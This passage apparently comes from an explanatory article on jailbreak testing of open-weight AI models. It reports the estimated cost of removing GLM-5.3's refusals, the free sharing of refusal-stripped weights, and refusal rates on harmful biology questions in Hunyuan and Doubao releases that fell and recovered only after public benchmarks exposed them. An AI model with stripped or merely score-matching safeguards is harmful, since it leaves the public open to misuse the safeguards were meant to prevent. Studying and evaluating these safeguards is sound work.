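All of this assumes jailbreak tests of open-weight models measure something useful, which some people doubt. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees report that cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. Only one person has to pay this, because anyone who removes a model's refusals can share the altered weights for others to download free, as Hartford does with his Dolphin models.

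The tests still show how easily unskilled users can misuse the models. Even after someone shares an altered copy of one of the largest models, most people couldn't run it themselves and would have to find a company willing to host it.

Publishing the results may also push developers to do better. Remler reports that refusal rates on a set of harmful biology questions fell from 98% to 6% in later releases of Tencent's Hunyuan models, and from 96% to 7% in those of ByteDance's Doubao models. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks had revealed the drop. He concludes that Chinese developers add safeguards to match published scores instead of building them in from the start. The timing alone doesn't prove this, but it suggests that people at the companies were reading the results.

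Removing GLM-5.3's refusals before testing its capabilities would cost $4,400, a small expense for a government agency, but CAISI has not reported doing this with any Chinese model.
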